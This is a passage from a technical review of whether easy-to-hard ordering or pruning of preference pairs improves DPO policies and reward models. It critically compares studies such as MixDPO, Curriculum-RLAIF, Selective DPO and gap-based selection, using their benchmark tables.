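They report significant gains over standard DPO, pooled pairs and Curri-DPO on MT-Bench and other conversation tests. Their controls, which include a random curriculum and DPO on the pooled data in random order, are better than those in most studies in this area, and they give standard deviations over five seeds. But choosing among four paths still favours the curriculum. If all four were equally good, the best would beat their average by about one standard deviation by luck alone, so a gain is convincing only if it is clearly larger than that or if the researchers choose the path before seeing the test results.

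### Supervised training on the closest pairs

Researchers disagree about whether to use close pairs for DPO. *G-Zero* (2026), a method in which a language model generates its own training data, keeps pairs with small quality gaps for DPO, arguing that pairs with a massive gap often give "diminishing returns". Pang and colleagues agree that close pairs are useful but argue that DPO is the wrong way to train on them.

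Pang and colleagues treat the closest pairs differently because of a known fault in DPO called likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops more. They think this is more likely when the answers are nearly identical. Their method, MixDPO, sorts UltraFeedback by rating difference and applies DPO to the easier pairs. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 closest pairs, training the model to reproduce the preferred answer and ignoring the rejected one. Reward-model training has no direct counterpart to this second step, because a reward model doesn't generate answers.

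The table compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO for two base models. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark's length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Test | Llama 3 8B: DPO | Llama 3 8B: MixDPO | Mistral 7B: DPO | Mistral 7B: MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.4% | 14.4% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
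| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 16.8% | 36.7% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 20.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| MT-Bench score | 5.94 | 6.17 | 5.14 | 5.55 |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the Llama model did worse with MixDPO than with DPO. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Llama scored 54.0% with MixDPO and 52.5% with DPO, while Mistral scored 38.5% and 30.5%. Mistral had also scored 38.5% before any preference training, so MixDPO avoided the loss seen with DPO but did not improve on the starting score. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points.

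The table does not isolate the effect of ordering, because its DPO models came from another team's public release and MixDPO changes the loss as well as the order. Pang and colleagues compared random with sorted order under the plain DPO loss and found that sorting improved results on AlpacaEval 2. They also found a separate gain from the supervised step. However, their standard errors of about one point reflect the sampling of test prompts and don't measure how much the results would change if they retrained the model.

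Two of their other tests suggest that it could change a lot. One imitated noisy ratings by swapping the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that the supervised step trained on the wrong tenth. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Neighbouring tenths of a ranking should contain rather similar pairs, so either the method depends on exactly which pairs receive supervised training, or its results vary widely between runs. Only repeated runs could show which. The other test extended the supervised step from about a tenth of the data to roughly 18,700 pairs and then 30,700, and the length-controlled win rate dropped to 6.5% and then to 3.8%.

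### Staged-Competence for safety training

Kumar, Smith and Yadav's experiments come closest to a clean test of order, because they compare several schedules on the same pairs with almost the same number of steps. They rank pairs with the base model before any preference training. The model writes its own answer $\hat{y}$ to each prompt, and a small sentence encoder turns this answer, the safe answer $y^+$ and the unsafe answer $y^-$ into vectors. The margin is

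$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-}),$$

where $e$ is an answer's vector and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. A pair is easy if the model's own answer already resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one. Unlike Curri-DPO's ranking, this one can compare any two pairs in the dataset.

The signal is noisy because it rests on a single sampled answer per prompt. The base models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Yi without their usual safety training, and they gave harmful answers to 73–94% of the prompts in three safety tests, so most of their answers to the training prompts were probably harmful too. If so, the margin may partly reflect how similar the wording of the two recorded answers is, rather than how much the model already knows about safety.

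In one of the two source datasets, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had marked only which of two answers was safer. Before training, the team had a language model check every pair and kept 10,931 of 92,840. Label noise is therefore less likely to explain any gain here than it would be on the raw data.

The table shows results averaged over the three base models, with three training seeds for each. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the safe answer a higher probability. The last column shows the average rate of harmful answers on the three safety tests, whose prompts differ from the training data.

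| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference updates | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 86.2% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| Square-root competence | Pool that widens over the whole run | No | 86.2% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Yes | 88.1% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, widening pool within each | Yes | 88.0% | 9.9% |

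The accuracy column is the closest this experiment comes to testing a reward model, and sorting alone barely changed it. The sequential run was 0.1 points ahead of the random one, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.1 to 0.4 points. Only the two methods that update the reference model did better, by about two points, which is more than the variation between seeds explains. No run combined randomly composed blocks with reference updates, so the experiment cannot show whether the gain comes from staging by difficulty or from the updates. If it comes from the updates, a reward model would not benefit.

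The schedule has a larger effect on the rate of harmful answers, though an uneven one. On AdvBench, one of the three safety tests, sequential order cut the Llama model's rate from 15.6% to 8.5%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.3 points. The Qwen model's rate fell from 45.9% to 41.2%, but its standard deviation under random order was 10.3 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Staged-Competence reduced Qwen's rate to 9.7%, a drop much larger than the variation between seeds, and had the lowest rate for every combination of model and test. The widening pool alone lowered the average rate by almost ten points, without stages or reference updates, so it accounts for much of the improvement. By the arithmetic for step 4, Staged-Competence also gives the hardest pairs very few updates, so its advantage over sequential order may come from training less on hard pairs.

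The following findings each rest on one training run per setting. Staged-Competence trained on 75% of the data matched or beat standard DPO trained on all of it, for both models tested. Its advantage in the rate of harmful answers grew with the size of the Qwen model, from 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion. Single runs are a weak basis for such comparisons, because results can vary widely between runs. In the data experiment, the Qwen model trained on the full data gave harmful answers to 0.4% of AdvBench prompts, while the same method averaged 9.7% across three seeds on a slightly different split of the data.

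The third finding comes from a larger and noisier dataset of 45,175 pairs. Staged-Competence lowered the Qwen model's average rate of harmful answers from 58.5% to 23.2%, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 61.0% to 62.1%. For the Llama model, the rate fell from 72.2% to 65.6% and accuracy stayed at about 63%. A schedule can thus greatly change a policy's answers while barely improving its ability to rank pairs, which is what a reward model has to do.

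## Staged curricula tested on reward models

The most direct evidence on whether staged schedules improve reward models comes from experiments with Curriculum-RLAIF, a method by Lin and colleagues. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the preference labels instead of a person.

### How Curriculum-RLAIF builds its pairs

Most curricula rank existing pairs, but Lin and colleagues generate pairs of roughly known difficulty by varying the base model's input. The model sees either the user's prompt alone or the prompt with a hint that asks for a good answer, such as a harmless one, or a bad one. Each of the four stages uses a different quarter of the prompts.

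| Stage | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contrastive pairs | Written with the good hint | Written with the bad hint | The hints |
| 2. Bridging pairs | Written without a hint | Written with the bad hint | The hints |
| 3. Bridging pairs | Written with the good hint | Written without a hint | The hints |
| 4. Random pairs | Written without a hint | Written without a hint | LLaMA-3.3-70B as judge |

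Only the last quarter needs a judge, LLaMA-3.3-70B, which writes out its reasons before picking an answer. The labelling has two rounds to offset any preference for the answer in a particular position.

Before building the curriculum, the team confirmed on OpenAI's summarisation data that close pairs are harder to judge. Where annotators had been less confident, the 70-billion-parameter judge agreed with the human label less often, and so did an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on AI labels in the usual way. To check its own stages, the team used the external reward model's score gap, which tracks annotators' confidence on the summarisation data. On a scale from 0 to 5, the most common gap fell from near 5 in the first stage to near 0 in the last, with considerable overlap between neighbouring stages. The team compared the gap with annotators' confidence only on summaries, so using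 it for harmlessness and helpfulness is an extrapolation.

Labels from hints can also be wrong. In the bridging pairs, GPT-4o preferred the answer labeled worse in 1–3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter base model, 4–9% for an 8-billion one and 11–15% for a 2-billion one, not counting ties. Small models follow the hints less reliably, so their middle stages are noisier than one would expect from the argument for easy pairs.

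### Accuracy and win rates

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with human labels. Conventional training uses random pairs throughout, all labelled by the 70-billion-parameter judge.

| Base model | Training pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Random (conventional) | 59% | 69% | 71% |
| Gemma 2B | Contrastive only | 61% | 67% | 72% |
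| Gemma 2B | Four stages | 68% | 72% | 79% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Random (conventional) | 71% | 76% | 82% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Contrastive only | 65% | 77% | 78% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Four stages | 77% | 81% | 89% |

The staged models are 3 to 9 points more accurate than the conventional ones. On summaries, the improvement was most notable where annotators' confidence was low, which is where a curriculum is most needed. But the staged and conventional runs differ in data as well as order, because conventional training never includes a hinted answer. Lin and colleagues don't report accuracy for training on the same four kinds of pair in any other order, and their table gives no measure of variation between runs, only one figure per cell.

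The orders can be compared only through the policies that PPO trained against these reward models. GPT-4o judged each policy's answers against the base model's. The table below averages the win rates over nine combinations of three tasks and three base models, including Qwen2.5-32B. The win rate for each combination is an average of five runs.

| How the pairs are ordered | Random pairs only | All four kinds of pair |
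|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 87.3% | Not tested |
| By the gap of an external 70B reward model | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| By the implicit gap from DPO | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| By the learner's own gap, re-ranked before each stage | 90.2% | 92.8% |
| By the four stages as built | Not applicable | 93.4% |

The first column is the fairest test of order because every run in it uses the same number and kind of pairs. Sorting by the learner's own gap beat conventional training in all nine combinations, by 1 to 7 points and by 2.9 on average. A one-point difference is within the variation between runs, but gains in all nine are unlikely to be chance, even though the combinations share base models and tasks.

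The external model's gap was a less reliable guide to difficulty. Using it raised the win rate on summaries by 3 to 6 points for all three base models, but lowered it by 1 to 3 points on harmlessness and helpfulness for the two larger ones. One possible reason is that the team had checked the gap against human judgments only on summaries. Another is the objection behind self-paced learning, that what an outside judge considers easy may not be easy for the model being trained.

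Moving from random pairs to all four kinds added about 2.5 points under every ranking. Lin and colleagues conclude that the methods converge once they share the same data. This holds for their built-in stages and the learner's own gap, which end up 0.6 points apart instead of 3.2, and the built-in stages need no re-ranking. It holds less well for the external model, which remains 1.8 points behind the learner's own gap on both kinds of data. Better data therefore seems to account for almost as much of the 6.1-point difference between the full method and conventional training as order does.

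### What the disordered run shuffles

The team also trained on the same four kinds of pair in other orders. For LLaMA-3-8B the policies' win rates were:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages from easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Stages in shuffled order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Stages from hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Conventional (random pairs, no stages) | 88% | 90% | 85% |

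These figures support easy-first order less strongly than they appear to, because the shuffled run keeps the four blocks whole and changes only their sequence. The model still trains on one kind of pair at a time, and the usual control, with all four kinds mixed in every batch, is missing. The 7-point lead on harmlessness is therefore over another staged schedule, one that did slightly worse than conventional training on two of the three tasks. Reversed stages did much worse than conventional training on all three. Training in blocks can evidently hurt performance when the order is wrong, so the gap between the right and wrong orders overstates the gain over training without blocks.

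The kind of answers the reward model was trained on last could also explain the ranking of these runs, even if difficulty had no effect. Random pairs are the only ones in which both answers come from the unassisted base model, and those answers most resemble what the policy writes when PPO begins. A curriculum that ends on random pairs therefore finishes with answers like those the reward model is about to score, while the reversed curriculum finishes with exaggerated contrasts that it will rarely have to score. The sorted runs on random pairs avoid this problem, and they gained about 3 points rather than 7 to 13.

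Two other schedules separate the effect of the bridging pairs from the effect of a gradual transition. One shifted the mixture from contrastive to random pairs in steps of a fifth, with no bridging pairs, and won 86%, 91% and 88% with LLaMA-3-8B. In the other, the model was asked to improve and to worsen its own unassisted answer, which makes the quality order more certain. This schedule won 89%, 90% and 90%. Both did worse than the original four stages. Lin and colleagues attribute the second schedule's weaker result to lower diversity, since the three answers to a prompt depend on one another.

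None of the three tasks involves coding or mathematics. The team does report GSM8K scores for LLaMA-3-8B, which solved 58.9% of the problems before alignment, 59.1% after conventional training and 59.8% after the curriculum. Differences of about a point are no larger than the sampling error on a test of 1,319 questions. The scores suggest that the method did not damage the policy's maths, but they don't measure whether the reward model could judge a proof. No run ranked its pairs by human difficulty, so the comparison of internal and external signals is between two models.

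### A process reward model for maths

Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of training order on mathematics, using the same pairs in both runs. They fine-tuned Qwen-PRM-7B with the Bradley–Terry loss on their step pairs, ranked by the gap between the model's own scores for the two steps. The 12,000 pairs in this comparison were mostly easy. About 7,000 had a gap above 0.5, out of a maximum of 1, and the hardest 1,000 had gaps between 0.1 and 0.2. Both runs therefore excluded pairs that the model ranked wrongly or could barely separate.

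| Model | Score on PRMBench | Incorrect steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.5 | 69.3% |
| 12,000 pairs, no curriculum | 67.0 | 61.1% |
| 12,000 pairs, curriculum | 67.3 | 60.6% |
| 132,000 pairs, curriculum | 68.0 | 47.1% |

On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-by-step judgements, the curriculum added 0.3 points to the score, whereas the change to a pairwise loss had added 1.5. When the team redrew the boundaries between stages on the larger dataset, the final score ranged from 67.8 to 68.2, so the choice of boundaries mattered about as much as the curriculum. The small overall gain combined better detection of redundant or circular steps (from 54.9 to 57.8) with a slightly lower score on the benchmark's soundness section (from 71.6 to 70.7).

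A theorem in the same work helps to put these numbers in proportion. Suppose a share $p$ of a policy's solutions are correct, and a yes-or-no reward model accepts every correct solution and a share $\alpha$ of the incorrect ones. As the number of samples grows, best-of-N selection picks a correct solution with probability

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P^{(N)} = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

More samples cannot raise the result above this ceiling, because the selector cannot rank the solutions it accepts. If half of the solutions are correct and the step-level error rates in the table also apply to whole solutions, the ceiling is 62.1% without the curriculum and 62.3% with it. The second assumption is only a rough one. The larger dataset raises the ceiling to 68.0%, but there is no shuffled run on that dataset, so the curriculum's share of the improvement is unknown.

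Results on harder maths are less encouraging. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. After each stage, the team reports the model's F1 score, which balances accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. On GSM8K problems, F1 rose from 81.8 before fine-tuning to 82.4 after the third stage. On Olympiad problems, it rose from 66.7 to 67.3 after the first stage, then fell to 64.8 after the third. The later stages made the model more likely to flag a step as wrong, so it caught more errors but also rejected more correct work. Without a shuffled run on this benchmark, we can't tell whether the order or the hard pairs themselves caused the decline.

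The full method also improved program selection on LiveCodeBench's coding problems, although the training pairs came from maths solutions. That experiment compares the full method with the original model, so the curriculum may not have contributed to the gain.

### Formal specifications and reasoning judges

The closest thing to a reward-model curriculum for code is *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to translate engineers' requirements into signal temporal logic, a specialised notation for rules about timing. *RESTL* used four Bradley–Terry reward models of 8 billion parameters, each with its own criterion. One of them gives a higher score to the formula that includes more of the basic conditions in a reference formula. If a requirement says that the rear brake must engage when the radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse, a translation that omits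 the reverse gear has two of the three conditions and scores lower than one that has all three.

Fang and colleagues sort this reward model's training data by the number of conditions in the reference formula, fewest first. This measure of task difficulty takes no extra work to obtain. They report that the curriculum makes the reward models more accurate and their training more stable. Human disagreement cannot explain the gain, because the labels come from measuring each candidate against a reference. However, translating one sentence into one formula is much simpler than judging a long program, and the team deliberately sampled candidates that overlapped little, which probably left few close pairs.

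Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model to reproduce the reasoning of a 120-billion-parameter teacher on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, including multilingual maths and coding problems. It measured difficulty by how often a 20-billion-parameter model judged an example correctly in five attempts, with ties broken by length. It discarded examples that the smaller model got right all five times because they were too easy. It compared random, English-first, easy-to-hard and several hybrid orders, and easy-to-hard did best on validation data from HelpSteer3.

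This supports easy-first order for judges, although the best of several schedules may have won partly by chance. Most of the examples came from general-knowledge and safety datasets, so maths and code contribute little to the average result. Anugraha and colleagues also trained on written judgements with supervised learning, which has no reward gap for the curriculum to act on.

*JURIST* (2026) addresses hard code more directly, but it changes the weight of each training example instead of training in stages. On LiveCodeBench, its 1.7-billion-parameter judge chose among programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The programs it chose solved 67.2% of the hard problems, compared with 61.1% for random choice. Two larger reward models did worse than random, at 57.4% and 60.7%. Random choice already solved 98.4% of the easy problems, so a curriculum for code would have to improve results on the hard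 ones to be of much use.

### Curricula that change the kind of training

Several judges, such as the three-stage judge of Yang and colleagues, are trained with a "curriculum" in which mainly the training method changes from stage to stage. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that can run code to check an answer, using about 26,000 pairs that include maths and programming. *Progressive Multimodal Reasoning via Active Retrieval* (2024) trains a process reward model for problems with images, *ReasonGRM* (2025) trains a judge that reasons in text, and *VA-Judger* (2026) trains a judge of generated video with sound.

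Most of these use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several judgements of the same example and learns from how each judgement's reward compares with the average.

| Method | Stages | Do the examples get harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Supervised training, then DPO, then GRPO | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, filtering and supervised training | No |
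| *Progressive Multimodal Reasoning via Active Retrieval* | Comparing steps in pairs, then scoring single steps | No |
| *ReasonGRM* | GRPO, then supervised training, then GRPO on hard cases | Only in the last stage |
| *VA-Judger* | Supervised training on easy pairs, then on harder pairs, then GRPO | Yes, but the method changes too |

A gain from any of these schedules could come from the extra training method rather than the order of the stages. Removing a stage, as Yang and colleagues did, doesn't separate the two effects because it also removes that stage's training method. Even in *VA-Judger*, the easy first stage also teaches the model the required output format.

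Reinforcement learning also treats hard examples differently from the Bradley–Terry loss, and this affects what a curriculum can add. Let $p$ be the probability that a judgement picks the better answer, and let $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the judge's margin, the counterpart of a reward gap. A change in the margin changes $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the push on the margin is proportional to

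$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

In GRPO, an example's push on the judge is 0.5 if the judge gets it right half the time and 0.14 if the judge is right 2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair whose labelled order the model gives a 2% chance has a push of 0.98, almost the maximum. A mislabelled or hopeless pair therefore disturbs an ordinary reward model much more than it does a GRPO judge.

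The hardest examples often have no effect on the judge. With eight judgements per example, a judge that succeeds 2% of the time fails all eight in 85% of cases, and it learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. Xu and colleagues and *ReasonGRM* explicitly skip examples on which every judgement is right or every one is wrong. This rule works like a self-paced curriculum, because a hard example starts to count only once the judge occasionally gets it right. Adding an easy-first ordering might therefore help less than it would for a Bradley–Terry reward model.

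## Ordering hard pairs last compared with leaving them out

A curriculum that puts hard pairs last and a filter that removes them both start from the same easy pairs, so a gain over shuffled training could come from the order or from leaving out the hard pairs. Four runs can separate the two: all pairs shuffled, all pairs sorted, easy pairs shuffled, and easy pairs sorted. If order helps, sorting should improve results on both sets of data. If the hard pairs do harm, both runs on the easy pairs should beat both runs on all pairs, and sorting should matter little. The Curriculum-RLAIF runs with disordered stages keep every pair, so they don't test the effect of removing hard ones. The closest experiments to this design use DPO.

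### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues compared sorted and shuffled training on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They ranked the pairs by validation loss, which is a pair's loss under DPO models that had not trained on it. A reward model then judged the trained policies' answers on AlpacaEval 2.

The sorted runs did well on the easy pairs, then got worse as they reached the hard ones. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. A shuffled run on only the easy pairs (the easiest half of UltraFeedback, or 60% of the smaller dataset) did about as well as the sorted run did on easy pairs. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from excluding hard pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, still sorts the pairs it keeps, although this experiment provides little evidence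 that sorting helps.

They also looked for other causes of the decline. A sorted run stops training on easy pairs, so the model might forget them, but filling part of every batch with randomly drawn pairs did not help. Neither did raising or lowering the learning rate, or flipping the labels of the hardest 40%, though that last change was only a weak test of label noise. Flipping only the labels that disagreed with an external reward model raised the length-controlled win rate of ordinary DPO from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3 8B, far less than Selective DPO did.

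The examples that Gao and colleagues print suggest another cause, which they call a distribution shift. In the three easiest pairs for Mistral, every rejected answer is gushing baby talk, full of giggles and bounces. In one of the three hardest, the preferred answer is the gushing one ("Oh my gosh!") and the rejected answer is a plain "Yes". A model that has learned from the easy pairs to avoid this style is then trained on pairs that reward it. Sorting moves these conflicting pairs to the end of training, whereas pruning removes them.

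The table compares Selective DPO on the easier half of UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO on all of it.

| Test | Mistral 7B: DPO | Mistral 7B: Selective | Llama 3 8B: DPO | Llama 3 8B: Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
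| GSM8K | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The gains on the first three tests are large, but they probably overstate the effect of pruning. The win rates for ordinary DPO come from another team's work. Gao and colleagues chose to keep 50% of the data after comparing how different amounts scored on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, which they then used as a test. They also report that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, which judges often favour.

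GSM8K scores fell for all four models, though only slightly for Gemma 2 9B. Gao and colleagues say Mistral's score dropped because pruning difficult pairs removed many maths examples, and because the pruned model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test's fixed format does not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral back to 28.6%.

### The capacity claim

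Gao and colleagues explain their results by model capacity, arguing that a pair is too hard when the model is too weak to learn the distinction it contains. They tested this with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, using ten runs for each size on the smaller dataset. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used, and took its peak as the best share. The peak was at 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one.

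The steady rise fits the capacity claim. But a sorted run always trains on the hardest pairs last, so the peak shows where further sorted training starts to hurt, not whether a shuffled run on 81% of the data would beat a shuffled run on all of it. The share also depends on the dataset. Gao and colleagues settled on 50% for UltraFeedback, where they cite evidence of wrong labels, so moving a 7-billion-parameter model from the cleaner dataset to UltraFeedback changed the share by about as much as going from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

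If the claim is right, pruning should become less useful as models improve, so a developer could reasonably expect to prune the data for a small reward model and keep nearly all of it for a large one. But fourteen billion parameters is small by current standards, so applying the trend to the largest models requires a long extrapolation.

### Difficult prompts in self-play

In self-play preference training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and the first model trains on that pair with DPO. Xiao, Kim and colleagues ranked prompts by difficulty, measured as the mean reward of ten answers, and compared pruning prompts with ordering them from easy to hard. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model.

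| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, random order | 34.4% | 36.5% | 39.2% |
| All prompts, easy to hard | 33.8% | 34.8% | Not reported |
| Random 30% removed | 33.5% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Hardest 30% removed | 36.9% | 38.2% | 39.8% |

Easy-to-hard order was slightly worse than random order, while removing the hardest prompts helped. A control run with a random 30% removed shows that the gain did not come from training on less data. For Mistral 7B, removing the hardest half raised the length-controlled win rate from 29.2% to 31.0%. For Tulu 3, pruning added 2.6 and 2.3 points when two other reward models chose the answers.

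These gains are small next to the variation between runs. Three Tulu 3 models trained on different random samples of the easier prompts scored 28.2%, 29.6% and 30.8%. A gain in all four settings is unlikely to be chance, but the team chose the share of data to remove using AlpacaEval 2 scores. On Arena-Hard, which the team did not use for that choice, pruning beat the full data by only 0.6 points for Tulu 3 and 0.5 for Mistral.

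Xiao, Kim and colleagues tried supplying better preferred answers, since poor ones might explain why the model learned so little from hard prompts. Picking the best of 20 answers instead of five for the hardest prompts did not help. Taking the preferred answers for the hardest 40% of prompts from a 70-billion-parameter model cut the length-controlled win rate to 26.1%. They attribute this drop to limited capacity. It may instead occur because DPO has to raise the probability of text that the model would rarely write. This problem wouldn't apply to a reward model, which only scores answers.

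### The case for large gaps

Selective DPO keeps the pairs that are easy for a DPO model. Several other teams select pairs by reward gap but disagree about whether to keep large or small gaps.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for large gaps on statistical grounds. Most datasets have one label per pair, while the loss a developer would like to minimise is the average over everyone's choices. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the labelled answer and the reward model gives it a lead of $\Delta$. The loss on the single label and the average loss then differ by $(1-p)\Delta$. Lin, Lu and colleagues write the mean squared difference over the dataset as

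$$\mathrm{MSE} = \left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\right]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The bracket shrinks when people mostly agree and when the level of agreement varies little between pairs. Keeping only pairs with large, similar gaps achieves both. The alternative is to collect enough labels to estimate $p$ directly. They calculate that an evenly split pair needs 97 labels to estimate $p$ to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

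The formula multiplies two separate averages, which treats agreement and the gap as unrelated, even though the method uses the gap to estimate agreement. If the reward model is well calibrated, so that $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, the error on one pair is $(1-\sigma(\Delta))\Delta$, which is 0.09 at a gap of 0.2, peaks at 0.28 near a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.07 at a gap of 4. Near-ties therefore add little error unless the model has fitted their labels too confidently. For example, a pair with 55% agreement and a gap of 2 has an error of 0.9.

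Lin, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ranked the same data by the absolute gap, and trained a new reward model on the top-ranked share. They then trained a policy against the new model with PPO. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers to 512 test prompts with the dataset's preferred answers. The table gives the best result among the shares tried, with the share kept in brackets.

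| Training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO, Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Reward model and PPO, Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Reward model and PPO, Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The policies improved by 5 to 11 points, but the Llama 2 reward models ranked held-out pairs with about the same accuracy, whatever share of the data they had trained on. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, did rise, because it goes up when the reward gaps grow.

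The policies could improve under PPO even if the reward model's rankings do not. In the PPO objective, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A reward model trained on large gaps gives scores that are further apart, so it may push the policy further unless the PPO code rescales rewards. A developer could get the same effect by lowering $\beta$, and a comparison that tuned $\beta$ for each reward model would show how much of the gain remains.

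Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, reach the same advice by a different argument, which they call parameter shrinkage. They assume that each label reflects the true gap plus a random error. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the error is +2 or −2 with equal chance. The probability of the recorded choice is then the average of 98% and 50%, or 74%, which is what a gap of only 1.05 would give. Training on such labels shrinks the model's parameters towards zero. With a true gap of 6, the same error leaves a gap of 4.7, so clear pairs lose proportionally less. This shrinkage reduces the differences between a reward model's scores more than it changes their order. If every gap shrank by the same factor, accuracy would not change.

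Their experiments use DPO and two signals: the reward gap from an external 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the implicit reward gap from a 3-billion-parameter model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on sets of 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways and had GPT-4 judge its answers.

| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness | UltraFeedback |
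|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| External gap, largest | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External gap, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| External gap, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit gap, largest | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gap, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit gap, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both gaps large | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
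| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Near-zero pairs were 3 to 10 points worse than random ones in all six comparisons. The most negative pairs were 14 to 57 points worse. Grouping both as "hard" hides this difference. Training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, but stayed high on the near-zero pairs. Strongly negative pairs are therefore easy to learn, but they teach the policy to write answers that the judge dislikes.

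Neither signal was reliable alone. Pairs with the largest implicit gaps did worse than random pairs on summaries, and pairs with the largest external gaps did slightly worse than random pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. The two signals were only weakly correlated, and selecting pairs with large gaps on both worked well on all three datasets.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to remove the confounders that make these studies hard to compare. They assume access to an oracle reward model, whose scores are treated as correct, and use it to measure the reward gap between the two responses in each pair. They then train reward models, DPO policies and GRPO policies on easier (larger-gap) or harder pairs. Easier pairs gave better results in all three cases, with the largest advantage for smaller base models. The easiest 20% often matched or beat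 the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. The advantage also held when the reward estimates were noisy. Of the studies favouring large gaps, this one is the most relevant to reward models, because it covers them alongside DPO and GRPO and does not rely on one imperfect model to identify easy pairs.

### The case for small gaps

Qi and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit gaps because these change the model most during training. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench, whose reasoning section consists of maths and code pairs.

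| Dataset | All categories: lowest gaps | Random 10% | Full data | Reasoning only: lowest gaps | Random 10% | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human choices) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 83.5 |
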